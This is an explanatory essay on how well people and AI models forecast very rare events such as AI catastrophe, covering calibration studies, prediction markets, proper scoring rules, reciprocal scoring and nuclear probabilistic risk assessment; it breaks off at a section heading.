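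Forecasters did worse at the extremes. When they were 95 percent sure, they were right 90 percent of the time, so the outcomes they had given a combined 5 percent happened twice as often as they expected. About 8 percent of forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84 percent of these came true. The most confident forecasts were least accurate when forecasters made them soon after a question opened.

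An hour of training cut average overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people working alone. Trained people working in teams were overconfident by 0.7 points. Moore and colleagues don't report a separate result for forecasts under 1 percent.

The tournament's results don't show that 16 percent of all "impossible" events happen. Its sponsors deliberately left out easy questions, aiming for events with a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. A person who feels certain about a question that experts chose for its difficulty has probably overlooked something, which is unlikely for someone who feels certain that no large asteroid will hit the Earth next week. There were also only 344 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for many of the failures.

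Another way to test whether low forecasts carry information is to round them and see whether accuracy suffers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) did this with 888,328 forecasts from the same project. It divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into seven equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, so a forecast of 1 percent became about 7 percent.

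Blurring superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest bin made the average error 86 percent worse, or 32 percent worse on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, the average error grew by only 3.4 percent, and the blurred forecasts were slightly better on the median question. Under a scoring rule that penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily, blurring improved the whole group's extreme forecasts both on average and on the median question. Superforecasters seem to have had good reasons for going below 7 percent, while many other forecasters seem to have gone too low.

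However, this comparison with 7 percent doesn't show whether a superforecaster can distinguish 0.5 percent from 0.05 percent. Friedman and colleagues also treated their 888,328 forecasts as only 380 observations, one per question, because forecasts on the same question are correlated. Even if all 380 questions had been about rare events and none had happened, the results would have ruled out only rates above 0.8 percent. And the average forecast was made 76 days before the question closed, while a forecast in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 375 times as long.

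### Decades ahead

Few researchers have been able to check forecasts over periods closer to those that matter for AI catastrophe. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons.

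Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also declined faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage. These results give some support to listening to domain experts about rare events, but the experts' advantage depends on the domain, and nobody knows whether AI catastrophe is more like the spread of nuclear weapons or border changes in this respect.

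The researchers also asked how the results would have looked if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. When events are this rare, one more or one fewer can change which group looks better.

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began experiments at Harvard in which people gave ranges instead of probabilities. For each unfamiliar quantity, people were supposed to give a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. About 40 percent of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of 2 percent. People improved after feedback, but still missed around a fifth of the time. The questions were about facts, not future events, and people had little reason to be careful, so the size of the error may not carry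 over to professional forecasters. But the results show that people can be far too confident when they put their chance of being wrong at 2 percent.

### Longshots in betting markets

Betting markets offer far more data on unlikely events than tournaments do. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds roughly to a 5 percent probability. Economists have long found that bets on unlikely outcomes lose more money than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias. This suggests that bettors overestimate small probabilities, although they may just enjoy the chance of a big win.

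*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and found that low-priced contracts were heavily overpriced. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money after fees, so the events must have happened less than half as often as the prices implied. These errors can be small in percentage points. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, its price is off by only 2 points, but its buyers lose 40 percent on average.

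The evidence from Polymarket, a larger market, is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculates the return on purchases below 10 cents in several ways.

| How the purchases count | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
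| Every contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An "event" here can include many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, so counting each event once reverses the result. Shared causes again explain why the dollar-weighted interval includes zero despite covering about 100 million purchases. Purchases on the same event win or lose together, and a few events attract much of the money.

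When every contract in these results counts equally, longshots won slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points, but lost money on average. Both can happen at once. Suppose a 1-cent contract wins 0.5 percent of the time and a 9-cent contract wins 9.7 percent of the time. The average error is 0.1 points in the buyers' favor, but the average return is −21 percent, because buyers of the cheaper contract lose half their money. Measuring accuracy in percentage points could therefore hide large proportional errors in the smallest probabilities, which are the errors that matter for catastrophe.

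The direction of the bias also depends on the subject. On Polymarket, political longshots lost 16 percent when each contract counted equally, while sports longshots gained about 2 percent, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier research that found a reversed bias in betting on American baseball and hockey. So no standard correction applies to every low forecast.

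The market data don't extend very far below 1 percent. The lowest price on Kalshi is 1 cent, and the narrowest price ranges in the Polymarket analysis are a cent wide. Data from these markets could show that events priced at 3 percent happen 1 percent of the time, but not whether people can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting that nothing will happen is hard to beat on such questions,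 so they are a weak test of skill.

The clearest failure was on AI progress, which both groups underestimated. The institute compared the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
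| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result does not by itself show that superforecasters' low probabilities are much too low. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen. If each of the 38 questions had included an outcome with a 2.3 percent chance, the chance of at least one such outcome would have been 59 percent. The chance across all 38 questions matters because people are discussing this one for its surprising outcome.

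The result is better evidence about which group to believe. The experts gave it 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so by Bayes' rule it should multiply the odds in favor of the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7. If the four questions were independent, the ratios for all four results could be multiplied to give a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence. But a single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could explain all four results, so the real factor is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably closer to 3.7.

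Even a large factor would apply to views about AI progress, not directly to views about catastrophe. Forecasters who misjudge when AI will win mathematics competitions can still be right that it won't kill everyone. The error matters most if someone's low estimate of the risk depends on AI arriving slowly. The superforecasters' conditional forecasts suggest that this only partly explains their low estimates, since assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised their median probability of extinction from 0.225 percent to only 1 percent.

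The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

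### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI models can answer thousands of questions at low cost, but this may not solve the problem of sample size. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 events that had resolved before October 11, 2025. The best and worst models were about equally well calibrated in the middle of the scale. The best model, OpenAI's o3, did much better than the worst at probabilities below 10 percent or above 90 percent, where it was almost always right. Models made many forecasts in these ranges, which helps explain o3's better overall score.

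*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also found that models were fairly well calibrated on events with less than a 10 percent chance, but overconfident about events they rated as likely. One small model, Qwen-32B, assigned probabilities near 100 percent to events that happened half the time.

These results are encouraging, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. But a range from 0 to 10 percent groups forecasts of 8 percent with forecasts of one in a million. If a model puts 500 events in that range and five happen, its forecasts could be excellent, if they averaged 1 percent, or terrible, if most were one in a million. More forecasts from more models wouldn't help much, because the number of independent events is the limit.

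### How small probabilities become distorted

Psychologists and statisticians often describe errors in probability with a straight line in log-odds. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, give the standard version, which in words is:

stated log-odds = slope × original log-odds + intercept.

With an intercept of 0, a slope of 1 leaves every probability unchanged, and a slope between 0 and 1 moves probabilities toward 50 percent. For example, a slope of 0.6 changes the base-10 log-odds of a one-in-a-million probability from about −6 to −3.6, or about 1 in 4,000.

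| Original probability | Stated probability | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 2 |
| 1% | 6% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 40 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 4,000 | 250 |

The intercept moves the point where the distortion changes direction, from 50 percent when the intercept is 0 to about 1 percent when it is −0.8 and the slope is the same. With the −0.8 intercept, one in a million rises to 1 in 25,000, and 10 percent falls to 4 percent.

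In principle, you could reverse the distortion to recover someone's original belief. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 1,050 if their slope was 0.8, and 1 in 10,700 if it was 0.6. But nobody has measured their slope for questions like this. If they are overconfident at the extremes, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were, the correction should instead raise their estimate. The model also fits the XPT's public survey poorly. The slope would have to be about 0.23 to turn 1 in 30 million into 2 percent, so the change of format probably had an effect beyond the ordinary distortion.

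The slope might be below 1 for several reasons. One is that forecasts can't go below zero, which limits downward errors. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect. Suppose the right answer is 0.1 percent, and half of people err upward by one percentage point while the other half err downward. The first group says 1.1 percent, but the second can say no less than zero, so the average is 0.55 percent, more than five times too high. Peker and Wilkening add that forecasters who know they have little information may stay close to their starting point instead of giving an extreme answer.

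Another reason is that when a question names one outcome, people think of ways it could happen, while the alternatives remain vague. Moore and colleagues tried to limit this effect by making forecasters assign a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. That is easy for an election with three candidates, but the alternative to AI catastrophe is every future in which it doesn't happen. Listing a few of those futures is unlikely to make forecasters give them as much weight as a vivid story about extinction.

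Everyday experience may help explain why people ignore small risks that nobody has brought to their attention. Someone who takes a 1 in 1,000 risk 100 times has a 90 percent chance of nothing going wrong, and may come to treat the risk as zero. The log-odds model can't represent people treating a risk as zero, because no slope above zero turns a positive probability into zero.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

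Forecasts of extreme events are the subject of a heated argument between Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about such events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters. Their 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguishes bets with a yes-or-no result from situations where the size of the outcome matters. Tetlock thinks the paper treats their approaches as complementary, while Taleb thinks it does the opposite.

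Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade" when people use it to assess extreme risks. Their argument is about fat-tailed variables, for which the few largest events make up most of the total. Most pandemics kill relatively few people, for example, while a handful account for most of the deaths. The average death toll of past pandemics is little help in forecasting, because the next one could kill more people than all the others combined. They accept that the chance of exceeding some threshold can be easier to forecast than the average, but consider it nearly useless for managing risk.

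The mathematics is fairly simple. Let P(*K*) be the probability that an event causes more than *K* deaths. The expected number of deaths from events above that threshold is

*K* × P(*K*) + the integral of P(*x*) from *K* to infinity.

The first term treats every such event as if it killed exactly *K* people, and the second adds the deaths beyond *K*. For a Pareto distribution, a common kind of fat-tailed distribution, the total equals the first term multiplied by α / (α − 1), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The total is twice the first term when α is 2, eleven times the first term when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Probability Conflation* that α is below 1 for both pandemics and wars. A forecaster could therefore estimate P(*K*) very accurately and still not know how much harm to expect.

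Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, so they chose events in the 10 to 90 percent range. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argued that Taleb still needs probabilities. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and a government that wants to take some of these stories more seriously than others has to judge how likely they are.

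If superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both set their alarms to catch half of the real events, superforecasters would give a false alarm for about 16 percent of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters for about 31 percent. That is a big improvement when events are common. But if the same skill carried over to events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, superforecasters would give about 3,200 false alarms for every real event they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 6,200. Superforecasters would still be better, but a government could hardly act on either group's alarms.

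Tetlock and his coauthors concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer. They add that neither side knows at what probability this happens, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could adapt to extreme risks. Taleb's side was not persuaded and asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any decision. Tetlock's side had asked what a prudent US president would have done differently in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 percent. Both sides have a point, because a tenfold increase often should change a decision even though a two-point refinement often doesn't.

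Taleb's point about size matters less for AI catastrophe as defined here than for pandemics in general. The threshold is already about 800 million deaths, and only about eight billion people are alive, so the expected deaths given a catastrophe are finite and at most ten times the threshold. The probability estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The two sides disagree less about that probability than their tone suggests, since neither claims that success on 10 to 90 percent questions shows skill at estimating probabilities of one in 10,000.

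Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the usual methods for checking forecasts are poorly suited to extremes. They propose tools that test whether a forecaster's probability distribution is reliable for the largest outcomes. They tried the tools on forecasts of European rainfall, for which weather stations supply new observations every day. There is no comparable supply of data for checking forecasts of AI catastrophe.

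## How can forecasts of catastrophe be scored or rewarded?

Tournament organizers score forecasts once they know the outcomes, and they often pay people for good scores. People may change what they report to suit the scoring formula. For example, if organizers pay forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, someone who believes an event has a 0.1 percent chance would do best to report zero. By their own estimate, moving that 0.1 percent to "it won't happen" would increase their payment 999 times in 1,000.

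A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to report a probability other than the one they believe. Under the standard definition, given in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The two best-known strictly proper rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, treat small probabilities very differently.

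The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Some researchers use a two-term version, which doubles every score. The log score, written as a loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

### An event with a 0.1 percent chance

Let *q* be the true probability and *p* the reported one. Compared with an honest report, the expected loss rises by

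- (*p* − *q*)² under the Brier score, and
- *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) under the log score.

With *q* at 0.1 percent, the added losses are:

| Report | Size of error | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No finite factor | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 times too low | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too low | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
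| 0.1% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 times too high | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. A forecast of 1 percent is then 10 times too high, and a forecast of one in a million is 1,000 times too low. Compared with forecasting the true probability, the 1 percent forecast adds about 80 times as much to the expected Brier penalty as the one-in-a-million forecast does. Under the log score, the two forecasts add about the same expected penalty.

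Suppose an organizer deducts $1 million from a forecaster's fee for each unit of loss. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1 percent but reports zero loses, on average, only $1 more than by reporting 0.1 percent. Few people would spend an afternoon working out whether a risk is 0.1 percent or one in a million to save a dollar. With the log score, the same forecaster would lose about $5,900 on average by reporting one in a million, which is enough to justify the work. But this incentive shrinks with the probability. If the true chance were one in a million, understating it a thousandfold would cost about $6 on average.

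*The problem with the Brier score* criticizes the score because it can rank a forecast of zero above a roughly correct small probability. Under the formula, zero has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.25 percent should expect a worse score than one who says the event is impossible. The Brier score is still strictly proper, because an honest report of 0.1 percent has a better expected score than either. The problem arises when no forecaster has the right answer and the organizer wants to rank the wrong ones.

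*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the log and Brier scores for rare events and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous, which hardly describes AI catastrophe.

In practice, however, the log score is a problem when someone reports zero and the event happens, because the loss is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite. The Brier score for the same mistake is 1, which adds about 0.003 to an average over 300 questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that a forecaster can recover from that loss but never from an infinite one.

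Some critics consider this too harsh. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) replies that nobody should give zero probability to a possible event anyway, and cites Laplace's rule of succession. Under that rule, someone who has watched *n* trials without seeing an event gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial, which is never zero.

Organizers still can't collect an infinite penalty, so they might cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent, and shows that the capped score is no longer proper. If someone who believes 0.05 percent reports zero instead, they get the same penalty if the event happens and a slightly better score if it doesn't. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.27 percent gets the best expected score by reporting zero, so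 the cap can destroy the information about small risks that the log score was chosen to collect.

### Nobody can collect on extinction

Paying forecasters for accuracy assumes that someone will be around to pay and be paid. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares catastrophe forecasts to asking employees for the chance that their firm goes bankrupt. If the firm can pay them only when it survives, their best strategy is to report zero whatever they believe. Forecasters of extinction have the same incentive, even under a log score, because nobody would be left to suffer the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens.

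A catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity would leave most forecasters alive, but money might be worth little to them. Suppose they value a payment after a catastrophe at a fraction *w* of its normal value. Under any strictly proper rule, the report that serves them best is

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*),

which is close to *w* times *q* when *q* is small. If *w* is one-tenth, someone who believes 2 percent should report about 0.2 percent.

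Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still works if each forecast has only a small chance of being checked, so organizers don't have to score every question. But that chance must not depend on the outcome, and for extinction it does, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

A prediction market contract that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worth nothing to its owner in the only case where it pays, so its price should be near zero even if traders are worried. Another bias pushes the price up. If the contract trades at 1 cent and a trader thinks it should be at zero, the trader has to lock up 99 cents until 2100 to earn that cent. At 4 percent interest, 99 cents would grow to about $18 over those 74 years. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, traders have little reason to correct the price. So neither a price near zero nor a price of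 a cent or two is good evidence of how likely traders think extinction is.

Platforms that award points instead of money have the same problem, since a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of zero will score well in every future where anyone is alive to see the scores. Even for events that people would survive, a distant reward is a weak incentive. At 4 percent interest, $1,000 due in 2100 is worth about $55 today, and a 40-year-old forecaster would have to live to 114 to receive it.

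Prizes for the top few places cause a separate problem, because they can reward forecasters for understating small risks. If two people forecast a single event that has a 0.1 percent chance, and one says 0.1 percent while the other says zero, the one who says zero has a 99.9 percent chance of winning. This is true even under the log score, because the prize depends on rank and not on the size of the loss. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding more events does not guarantee honest reports when only the highest total score wins. Sempere and Lawsen found a similar incentive in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They also argued that the scoring rule on another site, Good Judgment Open, wasn't proper.

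### Reciprocal scoring

One way around the missing outcome is to score people against other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
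3. The organizer finds each team's median forecast.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that gets smaller as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median gets larger.

If forecasters win prizes for predicting another team's answer, the organizer can pay them within days, even if the question is about 2100. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to be careful and accurate will try to predict its answer by working out the right one themselves.

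The method can also reward forecasters who do little or no work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all do serious modeling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without any work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The lazy outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one person, say Anna, will always do the work, and if they all expect careful research to lead to the same number.

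That last assumption is a strong one for AI risk, where people have done a lot of research and still disagree. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20 percent, but expects the other team's median to be below 1 percent, earns more by reporting the lower number. The XPT's results are public, so forecasters can also use them to estimate roughly what a new group of superforecasters is likely to say.

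Private knowledge causes a similar problem. In Lehmann's example, a game pays two players for labeling a picture the same way. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx," because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. Large teams help when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is known only inside an AI company.

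Squared distance has the same weakness here as the Brier score when probabilities are small. If the other team's median is 0.1 percent, a forecast of one in a million has a squared distance from it of only 0.000001. Organizers could fix this by measuring distance in base-10 log-odds, where the two forecasts are three units apart.

### Does it work?

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited through Prolific. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th (the value they thought the result had a 5 percent chance of falling below) to the 95th.

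The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed to win one of five $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, where lower is better.

| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five forecasts |
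|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, the middle forecast (*p* = 0.40). With all five forecasts included, it did slightly worse (*p* = 0.03), and its improvement over the control group was about two-thirds as large as that of ordinary scoring.

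This is encouraging, but the study's conditions were quite different from those of forecasting AI catastrophe. The questions resolved within a month, and nobody had to estimate a probability below 5 percent. As Lehmann notes, participants were also predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, not those of a second group like their own. They could reasonably assume that the panel knew better than they did, whereas two teams of equals might not assume that about each other. Both scored groups also competed for a few top prizes, which don't guarantee honest reports.

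In a second study, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined forecast of total deaths was far too low. In August 2020, their median forecast for 2021 with no new policy was about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 for the year by late September. In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though by only about 15 percent on average.

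The most relevant result comes from a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann cites. People forecast more accurately when they were scored against a combination of others' forecasts than when they were simply asked, and this method worked about as well as the Brier score. But after reviewing more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because participants often don't understand how they work.

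### Knowing the answer or knowing the crowd

The XPT's organizers asked participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as make their own. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill is a sign of good judgment, the result is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected the skill and good judgment to go together, at least for short-range questions.

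But the pattern could also appear if nobody had any special insight, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. Suppose the median forecast is 0.4 percent, and two people each guess that it matches their own. The one who believes 0.3 percent misses by 0.1 percentage points and looks perceptive, while the one who believes 10 percent misses by 9.6. The participants most worried about AI overestimated others' worry, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would compare people whose own forecasts were equally far from the median.

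The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk, which is further reason for doubt. If skill at predicting others' forecasts were a good proxy for accuracy, the more accurate participants should probably have given lower estimates too. The resolved questions are a weak test, but for now the XPT result seems to reflect knowledge of the consensus more than of the risk.

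### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can also check a person's answers for contradictions. The chance of extinction from any cause can't be lower than the chance from AI alone, or higher than the sum of the chances from every possible cause. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that people often break such rules, for example by giving war anywhere in the world a lower probability than war in one region. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was higher for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than for the same outcome caused by AI in general, even though the general case includes loss of control.

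It's important to run these checks on individuals' forecasts, because a group's medians for the parts don't have to add up to its median for the whole. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent from any cause, while their medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens were 0.38, 0.074 and 0.01 percent, which add up to less than half of that. They may have been worried about other causes, or may not have checked that their answers added up, but the gap may also be only a result of comparing medians.

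Forecasts for different time horizons allow a similar check. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 0.03 percent chance by 2050 and a 0.38 percent chance by 2100 should also give it about a 0.35 percent chance between 2050 and 2100, assuming humanity survives to 2050. A researcher can ask for that number separately and see whether it matches. Conditional trees, which are sets of branching questions, extend this check to chains of events.

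These checks can catch careless answers, but they can't show whether someone's numbers are on the right scale. If you divide all of a person's risk estimates by 1,000, the parts still add up to the whole and later deadlines still have higher probabilities. The public's estimates of 2 percent and 1 in 30 million could therefore both pass these checks.

### Should underestimates cost more?

Some researchers argue that proper scoring rules are unsuitable for existential risk because underestimating the risk might contribute to human extinction, while overestimating it might waste money. They want a rule that penalizes underestimates more.

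Such a rule would change what people report. Suppose an organizer multiplies the Brier loss by ten whenever the catastrophe happens. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1 percent would minimize their expected loss by reporting about 1 percent. If a government takes that figure as the person's actual belief and also gives extra weight to avoiding catastrophe, it counts the same concern twice. A government that knows about the multiplier could correct for it, but that would cancel the rule's effect.

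Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should then decide how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to prepare for one that never comes. They also worry that skewed scoring rules would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They say that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1 percent, researchers should explain why smaller risks matter instead of inflating the forecasts. The arithmetic of the multiplier supports their view, because people who want to weigh the two errors for themselves can't use an inflated number.

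Organizers can still treat some errors as worse than others without encouraging exaggeration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* describes a family of proper rules, each of which checks only whether a forecast falls on the correct side of some threshold. If missing a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 percent. This rule gives 0.05 percent and one in a million the same score, but an organizer can combine rules with different thresholds and give more weight to the low ones. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 100 percent. The log score therefore already penalizes mistakes about small risks more heavily, while still rewarding honest reports.

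## What did engineers learn from estimating rare accidents?

Engineers have been estimating the probability of unprecedented accidents since at least the 1950s, when the US government wanted to know how likely a nuclear power plant was to melt down. They had no meltdowns to count, but pumps, valves and operators failed often enough to measure, so they calculated the probability of a meltdown from those failure rates. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Decades of operation have since tested some of the results.

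### Two backup pumps

Suppose a reactor has two backup cooling pumps, either of which can keep the core cool, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. To find the chance that both fail, an engineer draws a fault tree. The event to avoid, here a loss of backup cooling, goes at the top, and the events that could cause it go below. An "and" gate means all the events below it must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An "or" gate means any one of them is enough, so the probability of the event above the gate is close to the sum of their probabilities when those are small.

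The two pump failures belong under an "and" gate. If they are independent, the chance of losing both pumps is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

But the pumps are probably the same model, and the same crew looks after them. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment, gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both of them incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. Backup cooling then fails if the shared cause occurs or if the two pumps happen to fail separately:

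0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or about 1 in 20,000.

If one pump failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other pump, losing both is about 50 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Backup system | No shared causes | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
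| Three pumps | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two pumps, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |

A third pump adds almost no protection when the pumps share causes of failure, because whatever disables the first two also disables the third. Engineers who assumed independent failures would calculate a thousandfold improvement.

The answer now depends almost entirely on the 5 percent, which engineers call a beta factor. If it were 1 percent, the chance of both pumps failing would be about 1 in 91,000, and if it were 10 percent, about 1 in 10,000. The beta factor is also hard to measure. A few thousand attempts to start one pump give a rough estimate of its failure rate, but both pumps would fail only about five times in 100,000 attempts to start the pair.

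A fault tree covers one safety system, so engineers combine it with an event tree to get the probability of an accident. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. If the plant needs its backup pumps once every ten years, both will fail when needed about once in 200,000 years. If the pumps failed independently, this would happen once in 10 million years.

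### Before the first full assessment

Early estimates of the risk of reactor accidents were based on little evidence. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of a disastrous accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission also admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would support the idea that such a number could exist.

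A contractor tried again in 1965 and got answers between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) per year. As Bartel points out, a reactor with the lower risk would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards can produce such numbers. Four safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times will, if independent, all fail together once in 10 quadrillion. The commission attributed much of the error to common-cause failures and did not publish the results.

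### The Reactor Safety Study

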